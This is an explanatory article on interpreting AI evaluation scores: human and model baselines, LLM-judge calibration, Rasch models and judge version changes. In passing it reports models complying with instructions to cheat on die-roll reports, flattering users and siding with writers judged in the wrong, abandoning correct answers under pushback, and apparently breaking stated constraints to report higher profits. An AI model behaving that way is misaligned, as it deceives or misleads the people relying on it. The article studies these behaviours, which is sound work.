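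If almost nobody can do a task, an estimated human score means little. A perfect score is still meaningful if the answers can be checked, but a score of 10% on a maths benchmark doesn't show how the model compares with a good mathematician.

An earlier model is a convenient reference because evaluators can run it on the same items. The comparison shows progress but not whether either model is good, and dividing by the earlier model's shortfall can distort even the progress. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench*, tested models on 18 problems from contests in which teams have a few days to turn a real situation into a mathematical model. One of their measures uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the reference. With scores between 0 and 1, it is essentially

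index = 1 + (model's score − DeepSeek's score) / (1 − DeepSeek's score)

for each problem, averaged over all 18. GPT-6 Astra's index is 1.132, which means that it closed about 13% of the gap between DeepSeek and full marks. But when the researchers ran DeepSeek itself with different software around it, its average score barely moved (from 59.81% to 59.83%), while its index rose from 1.000 to 1.081. That equals the index of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 63.11%.

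The index can rise like this because it gives more weight to gains on problems where DeepSeek was already strong. Suppose the reference run scores 80% and 20% on two problems and a second run scores 90% and 10%. Both runs average 50%, but the second has indices of 1.5 and 0.875, which average 1.19. Subtracting one average score from the other avoids this problem.

### An award-winning paper as 100%

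For the benchmark's main score, Wu and colleagues built a reference solution to each problem by turning one award-winning paper into a program that outputs the paper's numerical answers. They originally set 100% at that paper's result. A model loses no points for beating the reference, but it scores zero if it breaks a stated constraint.

Two of the 18 reference solutions needed special treatment. In one problem, a chain of benches, carried in a traditional dragon dance, follows a curved path. Teams had to find the highest speed for the dragon's head at which no handle moves faster than 2 metres per second. At the peak, one handle moves 1.605 times as fast as the head, so the limit is 2/1.605, or about 1.246 metres per second. The award-winning paper checked only whole seconds, so it missed the peak and gave 1.406 metres per second, at which a handle would reach 2.26. Twelve models found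 the right peak and lost marks for it until the researchers corrected the reference.

The other problem asks for the most profitable way to plant crops. No plan can meet all the constraints in the award-winning paper, and its published profit came from an undisclosed method. The researchers replaced that profit with the exact optimum under constraints that a plan can meet, which was 58.7 million yuan in one of the two cases. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek reported 66.5 and 70.4 million. No plan can exceed the optimum under the same constraints, so both models must have used looser constraints or broken some. A scoring rule that never penalises a higher profit needs a thorough check of the constraints to distinguish a better plan from a solution to an easier problem.

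The current main score compares each model with all 94 usable award-winning papers and averages the results. This makes the score depend less on one team's choices, but it lowers the highest possible score wherever the teams disagree. On a problem about momentum in tennis, 10 of 11 papers concluded that momentum is real, while the original reference paper concluded that it isn't. A model scores 90.9% if it sides with the majority and 9.1% if it doesn't, so no answer can earn 100%. GPT-6 Astra's 36.4% is the average a model would get by siding with the majority in one of three runs.

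The dragon problem probably has a lower maximum too. The four models whose results the paper breaks down by problem all scored exactly 83.4% on it, although at least two of them gave the correct speed. This is likely because some of the award-winning papers contain other values.

GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 64.6% doesn't mean that it is about two-thirds as good as an award-winning team, because such teams may also score well below 100% on this scale. Scoring each award-winning paper against the others would show what those teams get.

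### People in the same scenarios as models

Few studies of behavioural traits test people and models in the same scenarios. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways of measuring sycophancy and found only one study with human evaluators, who rated overall performance. None of the studies measured whether people perceive models' answers as sycophantic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on honesty and other traits in 904 scenarios, and used people to check the automated scoring.

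Tests of whether models are candid about their reasoning also lack a human baseline. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the evaluator checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. Giving people the same questions and hints, and asking them to explain their answers, would show whether they also leave out the hint.

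The clearest comparison of people and models is on cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, with more money for higher numbers. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half the people refused, although they earned more by complying. The models overwhelmingly complied. This is good evidence about those models, but they are now old and newer ones may behave differently.

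Human honesty also depends on the situation. In another experiment in the same paper, 95% of people who reported their own rolls for their own profit were honest.

Two studies of sycophancy led by Myra Cheng at Stanford compare models with people who answered the same requests for advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) used 3,027 questions and eight models.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
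|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the question's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

These gaps are too large to dismiss, but the human answers in such studies don't represent people in general. In the second study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took their human answers from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies. A friend giving advice in person would probably be gentler.

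The second study also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The human baseline was 0%, but only because the researchers selected posts that the community had judged this way. If a fifth of voters had sided with the writer, a typical person's rate would be 20%.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that a gap between people's and models' moral judgments isn't necessarily sycophancy, because the two also disagree about moral questions in general. One check is to tell the story of a conflict twice, once from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) counts it as sycophancy if the model finds the narrator not at fault both times. A third version with a neutral narrator would show whether the model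 sides with whoever is asking or is lenient towards everyone.

Giving models the same wording as people doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave two models dilemmas in exactly the form people had received. When a model refused to answer because it was an AI, the researchers told it to choose an option. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Evaluators should therefore vary the labels and order of the options and average the results.

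### Whether the human rate is acceptable

A human baseline can show whether people behave as a model does, but not whether the behaviour is acceptable. A model that refused half of all instructions to cheat would roughly match the people in the die-roll experiment, but a company that used it to prepare tax returns would want it to refuse all of them. One reason to hold models to a higher standard than individuals is that a single model may advise millions of people, so one fault can harm many of them.

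Human behaviour may be a poor target in other ways. The people in the advice study offered reassurance in only 22% of their answers, and some of the people asking may have needed more. Cheng and colleagues say they wanted to describe how common sycophancy is, not to define ideal behaviour. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the same distinction for biases in reasoning in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. They argue that describing a model's biases is uncontroversial, but correcting them requires choosing which outcomes are desirable.

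For questions with a right answer, probability theory can supply a standard that doesn't depend on how people behave. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work that defines sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a hotel review is genuine, and a user who is right 60% of the time calls it fake. The odds that it is genuine become

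(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.56

which is a probability of 61%. The model should be less confident but keep its answer. If the user is right 80% of the time, the probability falls to 37%, and the model should change its mind.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six older models on this kind of task. The models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and a simulated user then contradicted every verdict. The models changed between 16% and 34% of their answers. The user objected whether the model was right or wrong, so the objections carried no information, but the models had no evidence of that. Their initial accuracy was only 52% to 74%, so changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. The size of the harm is also unclear, because the paper reports an average fall in accuracy of 6.3 points, but the reported changes from right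 to wrong (19.4%) and from wrong to right (6.1%) imply a fall of about 13 points.

### The case for rankings

If absolute levels are this hard to interpret, evaluators could instead only rank models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues for rankings in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calling them the main scientific product of benchmarks. Part of his evidence is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built to match the image benchmark ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

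*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyses 350,000 scores from model judges. With 30 items, one judge and one run, two systems had to differ by at least 0.58 to 1.24 points on a 0–5 scale, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to stand out from noise. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points. The candour test also has 30 questions and one judge. If its noise is similar, the smallest detectable difference on its 0–10 scale is between 1.2 and 2.5 points, and the half-point gap between the model and careful people could easily be chance.

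Adding items helps only up to a point, because one judge may consistently favour a system that another judge doesn't. In simplified form,

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × (a / items + b / judges))

where *a* is how much the systems' relative performance varies between items and *b* is how much it varies between judges. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.04, 30 items and one judge give 0.68 points. Using 300 items lowers this to 0.57, while keeping 30 items and using three judges lowers it to 0.51.

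These figures come from a panel of nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. If the panel is limited to the six current judges, a single judge could reach the usual standard of reliability on three of the four sets of items.

Anand's title refers to a more reliable method, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. With this method, judges agreed far more closely about the systems and one judge was enough, although this part of the study covered only 11 systems. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to run each pair in both orders. Small tests are still imprecise. With 30 items, two systems' win rates had to differ by 19.1 points for the test to tell them apart.

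Rankings can also depend on the instrument. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* notes that two sycophancy tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One test mainly measured agreement with users' factual claims, and the other produced the table of advice above. Both rankings may be right, so anyone who calls a model "less sycophantic" needs to describe the behaviour they mean.

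### Why a safety threshold needs a level

Even a perfect ranking can't show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Suppose a developer won't release any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge. Three models with scores of 20, 30 and 40 have the same ranking as three with 60, 70 and 80, but the developer could release all of the first group and none of the second.

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. A developer choosing between two designs may only need to know which one performs better, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs to know how well it performs. Other people bear the consequences if the regulator gets it wrong.

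Pairwise judging can help determine whether a model has crossed a threshold if one competitor is a reference of known quality. If the threshold is the help an experienced virologist could give, judges can compare each model's answers with a virologist's. A model that wins more than half the comparisons has probably crossed the threshold, provided that the judges can recognise the better answer. A small test may leave the result uncertain. With 18 wins out of 30, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 75%. A cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed until more comparisons showed otherwise.

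## Calibrating a model judge against human raters

A model judge can score thousands of answers overnight, but it may give a 4 out of 10 to an answer that a careful person would give a 6. To check for this, an evaluator has people score a sample of the same answers, measures how the judge's scores differ from theirs, and corrects for the difference. People's scores also contain errors, which limit how closely any judge can match them.

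### The highest agreement a judge can reach

Two careful people who mark the same answer often differ by a point or two. Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their errors, but the rest are unpredictable, so no judge can match the average exactly. The reliability of the average, usually called alpha, measures how little error is left:

alpha = variance of the true scores / variance of the average human scores

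An answer's true score here means the average it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. A perfect judge would always give the true score. The correlation between its scores and the human averages is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The errors left in the human averages are unrelated to the true scores, so the covariance equals the variance of the true scores, and the correlation reduces to √alpha, the *agreement ceiling*.

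Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives this ceiling and a lower figure for a judge that makes as much random error as one person:

- perfect judge: √alpha
- judge as noisy as one human rater: √(single-rater reliability × alpha)

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) applies both formulas to recordings of English learners. About 80 trained raters scored each recording for fluency. The reliability of their average was 0.979, and that of a single rater was 0.371. A perfect judge's scores would therefore correlate with the average at √0.979 = 0.99, and a typical rater's at √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60. Individual raters' measured correlations with the consensus averaged 0.62, close to the predicted 0.60. The median was 0.73, presumably because a few erratic raters pulled the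 average down.

Uehara's automated scorer combines measurements of speech timing with a language model's fluency score. It reached 0.82, higher than 81% of the raters. A standard formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.79 for three typical raters together and 0.83 for four. The scorer therefore performs somewhere between three and four typical raters combined, which is useful but well short of the panel of 80.

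Uto shows that a machine can agree with the average of two raters' scores more closely than the raters agree with each other. Most evaluators have only two raters per answer, and many mistake the agreement between those two for the most a machine could achieve. Essay scoring usually measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more than small ones. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, pairs of raters averaged 0.50, but the ceiling was 0.82 because averaging two raters' scores reduces the error. A published scoring system had reached 0.69 on a slightly different split of the data, which is well above human–human agreement but still leaves room to improve.

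The formulas assume that raters make their errors independently. If both raters give extra credit for length, averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias. A judge that rightly ignores length then can't reach √alpha, while a judge that shares the bias can get closer.

### Why beating one rater is not superhuman judgement

Suppose three people score an answer 4, 6 and 8, and a model judge scores it 6. The judge matches the average, while each person is at least two points from the others. The judge may still be no better at assessing the answer than they are. If most answers average about 6, it could come close to the averages by scoring every answer 6.

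In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), at least three people rated each of 1,200 figures from computer science papers on a scale of 1 to 10. The best model judge, GPT-5.6-Sol with a three-step scoring procedure, came within one point of the raters' average on 93.4% of the figures, while two raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. But most published figures are good, so giving every figure a score of 8.13, without using any information about the figures, comes within one point of the average 87.9% of the time, 16 percentage points above the raters' agreement with each other.

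The judge did better than a constant guess, since its rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the raters' average. Deng and colleagues warn against reading the 93.4% as superhuman, because it compares the judge with the raters' average, while the 71.5% compares individual raters with each other.

A fair comparison holds out one rater and measures both that rater and the judge against the average of the others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using answers in eight Indian languages that three people had rated. On whether an answer did what the task required, two people's scores correlated at 0.47 on average, and a judge's scores correlated with one person's at 0.42. Comparing the judges with the average of all three people raised their correlation to 0.52, which would have put them ahead of the 0.47 between people. Against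 the same two-person average, however, held-out people correlated at roughly 0.55 and judges at roughly 0.49.

Winning the fair comparison shows only that a judge predicts human opinion better than one person does. To show that the judge is better than people, evaluators need a standard that doesn't come from the same kind of rater, such as answers in which they have planted errors.

### Severity

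Correlation can't detect severity, a judge's tendency to mark harshly or leniently. If people give three answers 5, 7 and 9 and a judge gives them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. Correlation compares each score with the same rater's average, so deducting the same amount from every score doesn't change it. An evaluator can only see the judge's severity, three points here, by subtracting one set of scores from the other.

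Quadratic weighted kappa falls when a judge scores too harshly, scores too leniently, or puts answers in the wrong order, so you can't tell from a kappa of 0.30 which has happened.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how severely twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were English essays from an older scoring competition. Every judge scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the main analyses before collecting the scores.

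On the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges' scores had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. The harshest and most lenient judges differed in severity by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
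| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

An evaluator who chose the judge with the highest correlation would have picked Opus 4.6, which scored essays an average of 147 points below the human scores.

The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and Sunkavalli had no information about the individual raters. If those raters were too generous, every judge would look too harsh by the same amount, but the judges would still be 219 points apart. The English essays had two trained raters each, whose averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will have a wider spread than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the standard deviation for the judges was still 8 to 15 times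 larger.

A judge's severity also depends on the rubric and the scoring format. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the judges' order from lenient to harsh changed considerably for the English rubric but hardly at all for the Portuguese one. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also made some judges harsher and others more lenient. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's severity once and reuse the figure with another rubric.

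Some judges are harsher on good essays than on weak ones. On the Portuguese essays, judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that happened to get a generous rating, and an independent judge will usually mark those lower. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges were harsher on better essays in two of the four sets, showed no such pattern in the third, and were more lenient on better essays in the fourth.

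Several of the audit's predictions failed:

- Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest change in kappa was 0.029, and only changes above 0.107 would have stood out from chance. The test could therefore have missed small effects.
- A new version of a judge did not become harsher or more lenient while its agreement with people stayed the same. In four of five comparisons, agreement moved too.
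- Averaged scores from the best judges were not as accurate as a second trained rater's on most of the English sets.

The evidence on *halo*, when an overall impression influences separate marks for things like grammar and argument, was also inconclusive. The planned comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but in a later check on the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

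The judges had to answer in at most 100 tokens (word fragments), so they couldn't reason at length before scoring. Newer judges, or the same ones with room to reason, might be more or less severe. Sunkavalli's whole study cost about $460 in model calls, so an evaluator can afford to check a new judge directly.

### How to calibrate a judge

Calibration takes 30 to 100 answers that people have scored.

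1. Choose answers that cover the whole range of quality and come from the kinds of model the judge will mark.
2. Have at least two people score each answer with the judge's rubric, without showing them the judge's scores. Their agreement gives the ceiling.
3. Run the judge with exactly the prompt and settings it will have in use.
4. Subtract the judge's average from the people's average to get the offset, and check whether the difference changes between weak and strong answers.
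5. Fit a simple map, meaning a rule that turns each judge score into an estimate of the human score.
6. Test the map on held-out answers, which played no part in fitting it. With few answers, fit the map on four-fifths of them, test it on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every answer has been in a test.

Suppose the developer of the candour test collects human scores for 60 answers. The human scores average 6.0 and the judge's scores average 4.2, so the offset is 1.8 points. If the differences between human and judge scores on individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for the offset is about ±0.4. It would be ±0.6 with 30 answers and ±0.3 with 100.

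Adding 1.8 to both scores raises the model's from 4 to 5.8 and the careful people's from 4.5 to 6.3. The model is still half a point behind, but neither score looks like a failing grade now.

Choosing answers across the whole quality range can over-represent weak and strong ones. If the judge is harsher on strong answers, the unweighted offset between judge and human scores will then be wrong for an ordinary mix. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each group by its share of answers in normal use.

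Thirty human-scored answers may be too few to calibrate a judge that hardly agrees with people. Mukherjee and colleagues rescaled such a judge's scores to match people's on a health benchmark. With fewer than about 40 human-scored answers, the 95% interval for the correlation between the corrected scores and people's scores included zero.

### What each correction can repair

| Correction | How it works | What it repairs | What it leaves |
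|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Adds the same number to every score | Average severity | Severity that varies with quality |
| Linear map | Multiplies every score by one number and adds another | Average severity and a range that is too narrow or too wide | Uneven use of particular scores |
| Monotone map | Follows any curve that never falls as the judge's score rises | Uneven use of the scale | Answers in the wrong order |
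| Many-facet Rasch model | Estimates answer quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty together | Differences in severity between judges who marked different answers | A judge's disagreement about particular answers |

An offset or an ordinary linear map also can't correct the judge's ranking of answers. If the judge scores answer A above answer B but people rate B higher, any increasing function of the judge's scores will still rank A above B.

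Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 corrections on five datasets with five-point scales. Fourteen were significantly better than the raw judge, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Correcting errors in ranking requires information besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also uses the length of the answer to correct the score, because many judges give long answers too much credit, and this improved the ranking.

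A common way to fit a monotone map starts with the average human score at each judge score. Suppose people average 5.0 on answers the judge scored 3, 6.2 on those it scored 4, and 5.8 on those it scored 5. The last two averages are in the wrong order, so the method pools them. If the judge gave equal numbers of 4s and 5s, both map to 6.0, and the map no longer distinguishes them.

Monotone maps can also compress the top of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted such maps to an expert panel's scores to correct three medical judges that marked too strictly. The correction removed the average gap between the judges and the panel, but the maximum was still 5, so raising the scores pushed them closer together.

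*Quantile matching* is another kind of monotone map. If 30% of the judge's scores are at or below 4, and 30% of the human scores are at or below 6, then a judge score of 4 becomes 6. Subasic and colleagues ranked this method first overall, and it reproduced the human distribution best. It did poorly in Sunkavalli's audit, where, with 100 human-scored essays, an offset reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 160, a linear map reduced it to 154, and quantile matching reduced it only to 178.

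Sunkavalli attributes the poor result to overfitting, meaning that the map followed accidents in the 100 essays. But the arithmetic suggests that more essays would hardly have helped. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with them was 0.515. The straight line with the smallest error should then miss by

180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154 points

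and any linear map that reproduces the full human spread should miss by

180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177 points.

Both figures are within a point of the audit's. The straight line does better because it pulls uncertain scores towards the average, which reduces the error on individual essays but produces too few very high and very low scores. Quantile matching keeps the spread but makes larger errors on individual essays. The straight line is better for acting on single scores, while quantile matching may be better for estimating what share of answers people would give top marks.

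More flexible corrections need more human-scored data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole score distribution. With 100 human-scored answers, the two had about the same error on individual answers, and the linear correction matched the human distribution better. With 1,500, the network was better on every measure.

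### Many-facet Rasch models

The corrections above work best when people and the judge have scored the same answers. In a large evaluation, each rater often marks a different batch, and a low average may mean a harsh rater or a weak batch. A many-facet Rasch model separates the two. For each step up the scale, such as from 3 to 4, it assumes that

log(chance of 4 / chance of 3) = answer quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold for that step

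All four terms are numbers on one scale, and software finds the values that together best fit all the ratings. Suppose an answer has quality 1.0, the criterion has difficulty 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3. For a lenient rater with severity −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.0, so if the score is either 3 or 4, the chance of a 4 is 73%. For a harsh rater with severity 1.0, the right-hand side is −0.5, and the chance falls to 38%.

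The batches have to overlap, because the Rasch model can only compare raters who scored some of the same answers or are linked through other raters. It also needs some human scores to put the results on the human scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to human raters of summaries and another to LLM raters. The two fits show which raters are harsh within each group, but a severity of 0.5 in one group need not equal 0.5 in the other. Sunkavalli fitted people and judges together and set the human severity to zero. In that audit every judge had scored every Portuguese essay, so simple averages put the judges in the same order as the Rasch model, which wasn't strictly necessary.

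The thresholds can reveal faults that agreement statistics miss. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine models answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment calls for violence. Most questions had five possible responses, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On a working scale, each step up should require a more hateful comment than the last. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, so some middle responses were not the most likely response to any comment. Yet the models agreed well with each other on the violence question (0.76, where 1 is perfect). The usual remedy is to merge the responses that don't work.

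The basic model gives each rater one severity for all answers. It can't correct for a judge that is harsh only on good essays, or one that marks down a particular writer's style, unless the evaluator adds terms for those effects.

### What calibration does to a pass mark

Sunkavalli tested how an offset affects pass-or-fail decisions on the Portuguese essays, using Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, as the example. The pass mark was 600.

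| | Before calibration | After an offset from 100 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by people, failed by the judge | 56% | 10% |
| Failed by people, passed by the judge | 1% | 16% |
| Total wrong decisions | 57% | 26% |

The percentages are shares of all essays. Calibration more than halved the wrong decisions, but one essay in four was still on the wrong side of the pass mark. The offset removed the judge's average severity but not its disagreements about particular essays. Across the panel, such disagreements accounted for 14% of the variation in scores, nearly as much as severity (17%). Errors in the human scores may also account for some of the 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

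An evaluator can move the pass mark to reduce wrong passes and accept more wrong fails, or the reverse, or have people grade the answers near the mark. Which error matters more depends on the test. A harsh judge fails students who deserve to pass an exam, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it makes a model look less capable than it is, and a developer might release the model in the mistaken belief that it is safe.

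### Why repeated calls don't make a score more accurate

A model judge may give the same answer a 4 on one call and a 5 on the next. Averaging several calls removes this random variation, but it has no effect on severity, which is the same in every call. Sunkavalli's figures for the Portuguese essays show the size of each part, as variances:

- severity: 4,048
- disagreement about particular essays: 3,471
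- disagreement about particular essay topics: 245
- random variation between calls: 1,877

These variances add up to 9,641, so a single score from one judge typically differs from the average judge's score by √9,641, or 98 points. Averaging k calls divides only the last variance by k, so even with unlimited calls the typical difference is √7,764, or 88 points. Correcting a single call for severity reduces the difference to 75 points.

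Repeated calls were rarely necessary, since nine of the twelve judges were consistent enough (a repeatability of at least 0.80) after one call and the other three after two. Much of the random variation came from the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the cheaper judges gave nearly the same scores every time.

The steadier scores were still less accurate than a person's. On three of the four English sets, even the best judge's average of three calls differed more from the human scores than the two trained raters differed from each other. In the first set, for example, the typical error was 0.85 points for the judge and 0.63 points between the raters.

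Averaging several different judges helps more because their individual errors partly cancel, though the errors they share remain. For ratings of how natural an answer's language was, Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that the average of an unlimited number of judges like their five would correlate with two people's average at about 0.40. One judge reached 0.25, and a single held-out person reached 0.43. On the more objective question of whether an answer did what the task required, two judges together were enough to match one person.

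### RULERS

If a judge has to reinterpret a vague rubric for every answer, its standard may shift between answers, and a correction fitted afterwards can't repair those shifts. RULERS, the method described in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao et al., 2026), settles the rubric's interpretation first and adjusts the scores at the end.

In the first stage, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, with rules for what counts as evidence. The software stores the checklist with a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and uses the same checklist for every answer. In the second stage, the judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes the passages that support its decisions. A program checks that the quotations appear in the answer. In the third stage, a statistical model combines the checklist results into one score, and quantile matching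 aligns these scores with human scores. Hong and colleagues fitted this stage with 200 human-scored examples.

RULERS was compared with a judge's direct score, both as given and after the same kind of statistical correction that RULERS uses. The judge was always GPT-4o-mini, and the figures are quadratic weighted kappas.

| Task | Simple score | Simple score, corrected | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
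| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by English learners | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Text generated from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS was clearly better than the corrected simple score on the two essay tasks. On the other two tasks, its lead was within the margin of error, and on summaries it was behind when both methods had only 100 human-scored examples. With Llama 3.1 models as judges, a simpler checklist method did better on summaries. RULERS' agreement with human raters stayed fairly steady when the researchers reordered or reworded the rubric. It used more than three times as many tokens per argumentative essay as asking for a simple score.

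It is less clear which part of RULERS produces the gain. When Hong and colleagues removed the fixed checklist, the evidence checks and the quantile matching in turn, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.11 each time, but most of these drops are small compared with their margins of error. They did not test removing the statistical model that uses human scores to set the weight of each part of the rubric. That model can change the order of the answers, which a correction to a single score cannot do, so it may account for much of the advantage on essays.

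All the judges in these experiments were older models. A current model may interpret a rubric more consistently without a fixed checklist, which would make the gain smaller.

Keeping the interpretation of a rubric constant also preserves the rubric's mistakes. If a candour rubric rewards hedging, a judge using RULERS would still reward it and would support each score with an accurate quotation.

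## Replacing a judge and noticing when it has changed

A correction fitted to one judge can be wrong for its replacement. Suppose the developer of the candour test replaces its model judge with a newer version, and the next model tested averages 5 out of 10 instead of 4. The score may be higher because the new model is more candid or because the new judge is more lenient. Adding the old offset of 1.8 points doesn't help, because it was fitted to the previous judge.

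The developer can check whether a new judge scores differently from the old one by having both score an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers. Any difference in the scores beyond ordinary noise must come from the judge.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat scoring as two steps. The judge forms an opinion of an answer on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and then turns those opinions into one number:

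score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of opinions, w is the weight of each criterion, b is a constant, and g is a rising curve that converts the total into a mark on the scale. A new version of the judge can change w, b or g, with different effects on the scores:

- If only b changes, all answers move up or down together. The *origin* of the scale has moved.
- If w changes, some answers trade places, so their *order* has moved.
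- If g becomes nearly flat, answers of different quality get the same score, and the scale has lost *resolution*.

An evaluator can convert old scores to a new judge's scale if the new judge only shifts every score by the same amount, but not if it ranks the items differently. Suppose proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B gets 4 and 8. A judge that weights the criteria equally gives both a 6. If the new judge puts three-quarters of the weight on soundness, A gets 7 and B gets 5. No formula can convert the old overall scores, because it would have to turn a 6 into both a 7 and a 5.

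The model assumes that both versions form the same opinions and differ only in how they turn them into a score, which is often untrue. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the two versions' written justifications for proposals whose score had changed by at least a point. The two versions gave the same assessment but a different score in 46% of these cases for one pair of judges, and in 19% and 16% for the other two pairs. The three categories therefore describe how the scores changed better than they explain why.

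### Three pairs of adjacent versions

Zhang and Yang used 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, along with human reviewers' scores and confirmed flaws. The anchor set was 48 of these proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Three pairs of open-weight judges scored the proposals. The researchers fixed the exact weights of every judge and registered their main tests before collecting scores.

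| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change on anchors | +0.31 | −0.30 | +0.65 |
| Average change on other proposals | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The first three rows are in standard deviations, and a positive change means the new judge is more lenient. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient than the older one by about 0.3 standard deviations on both sets of proposals.

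Gemma's small average change is misleading because changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Its scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but rose by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the highest third.

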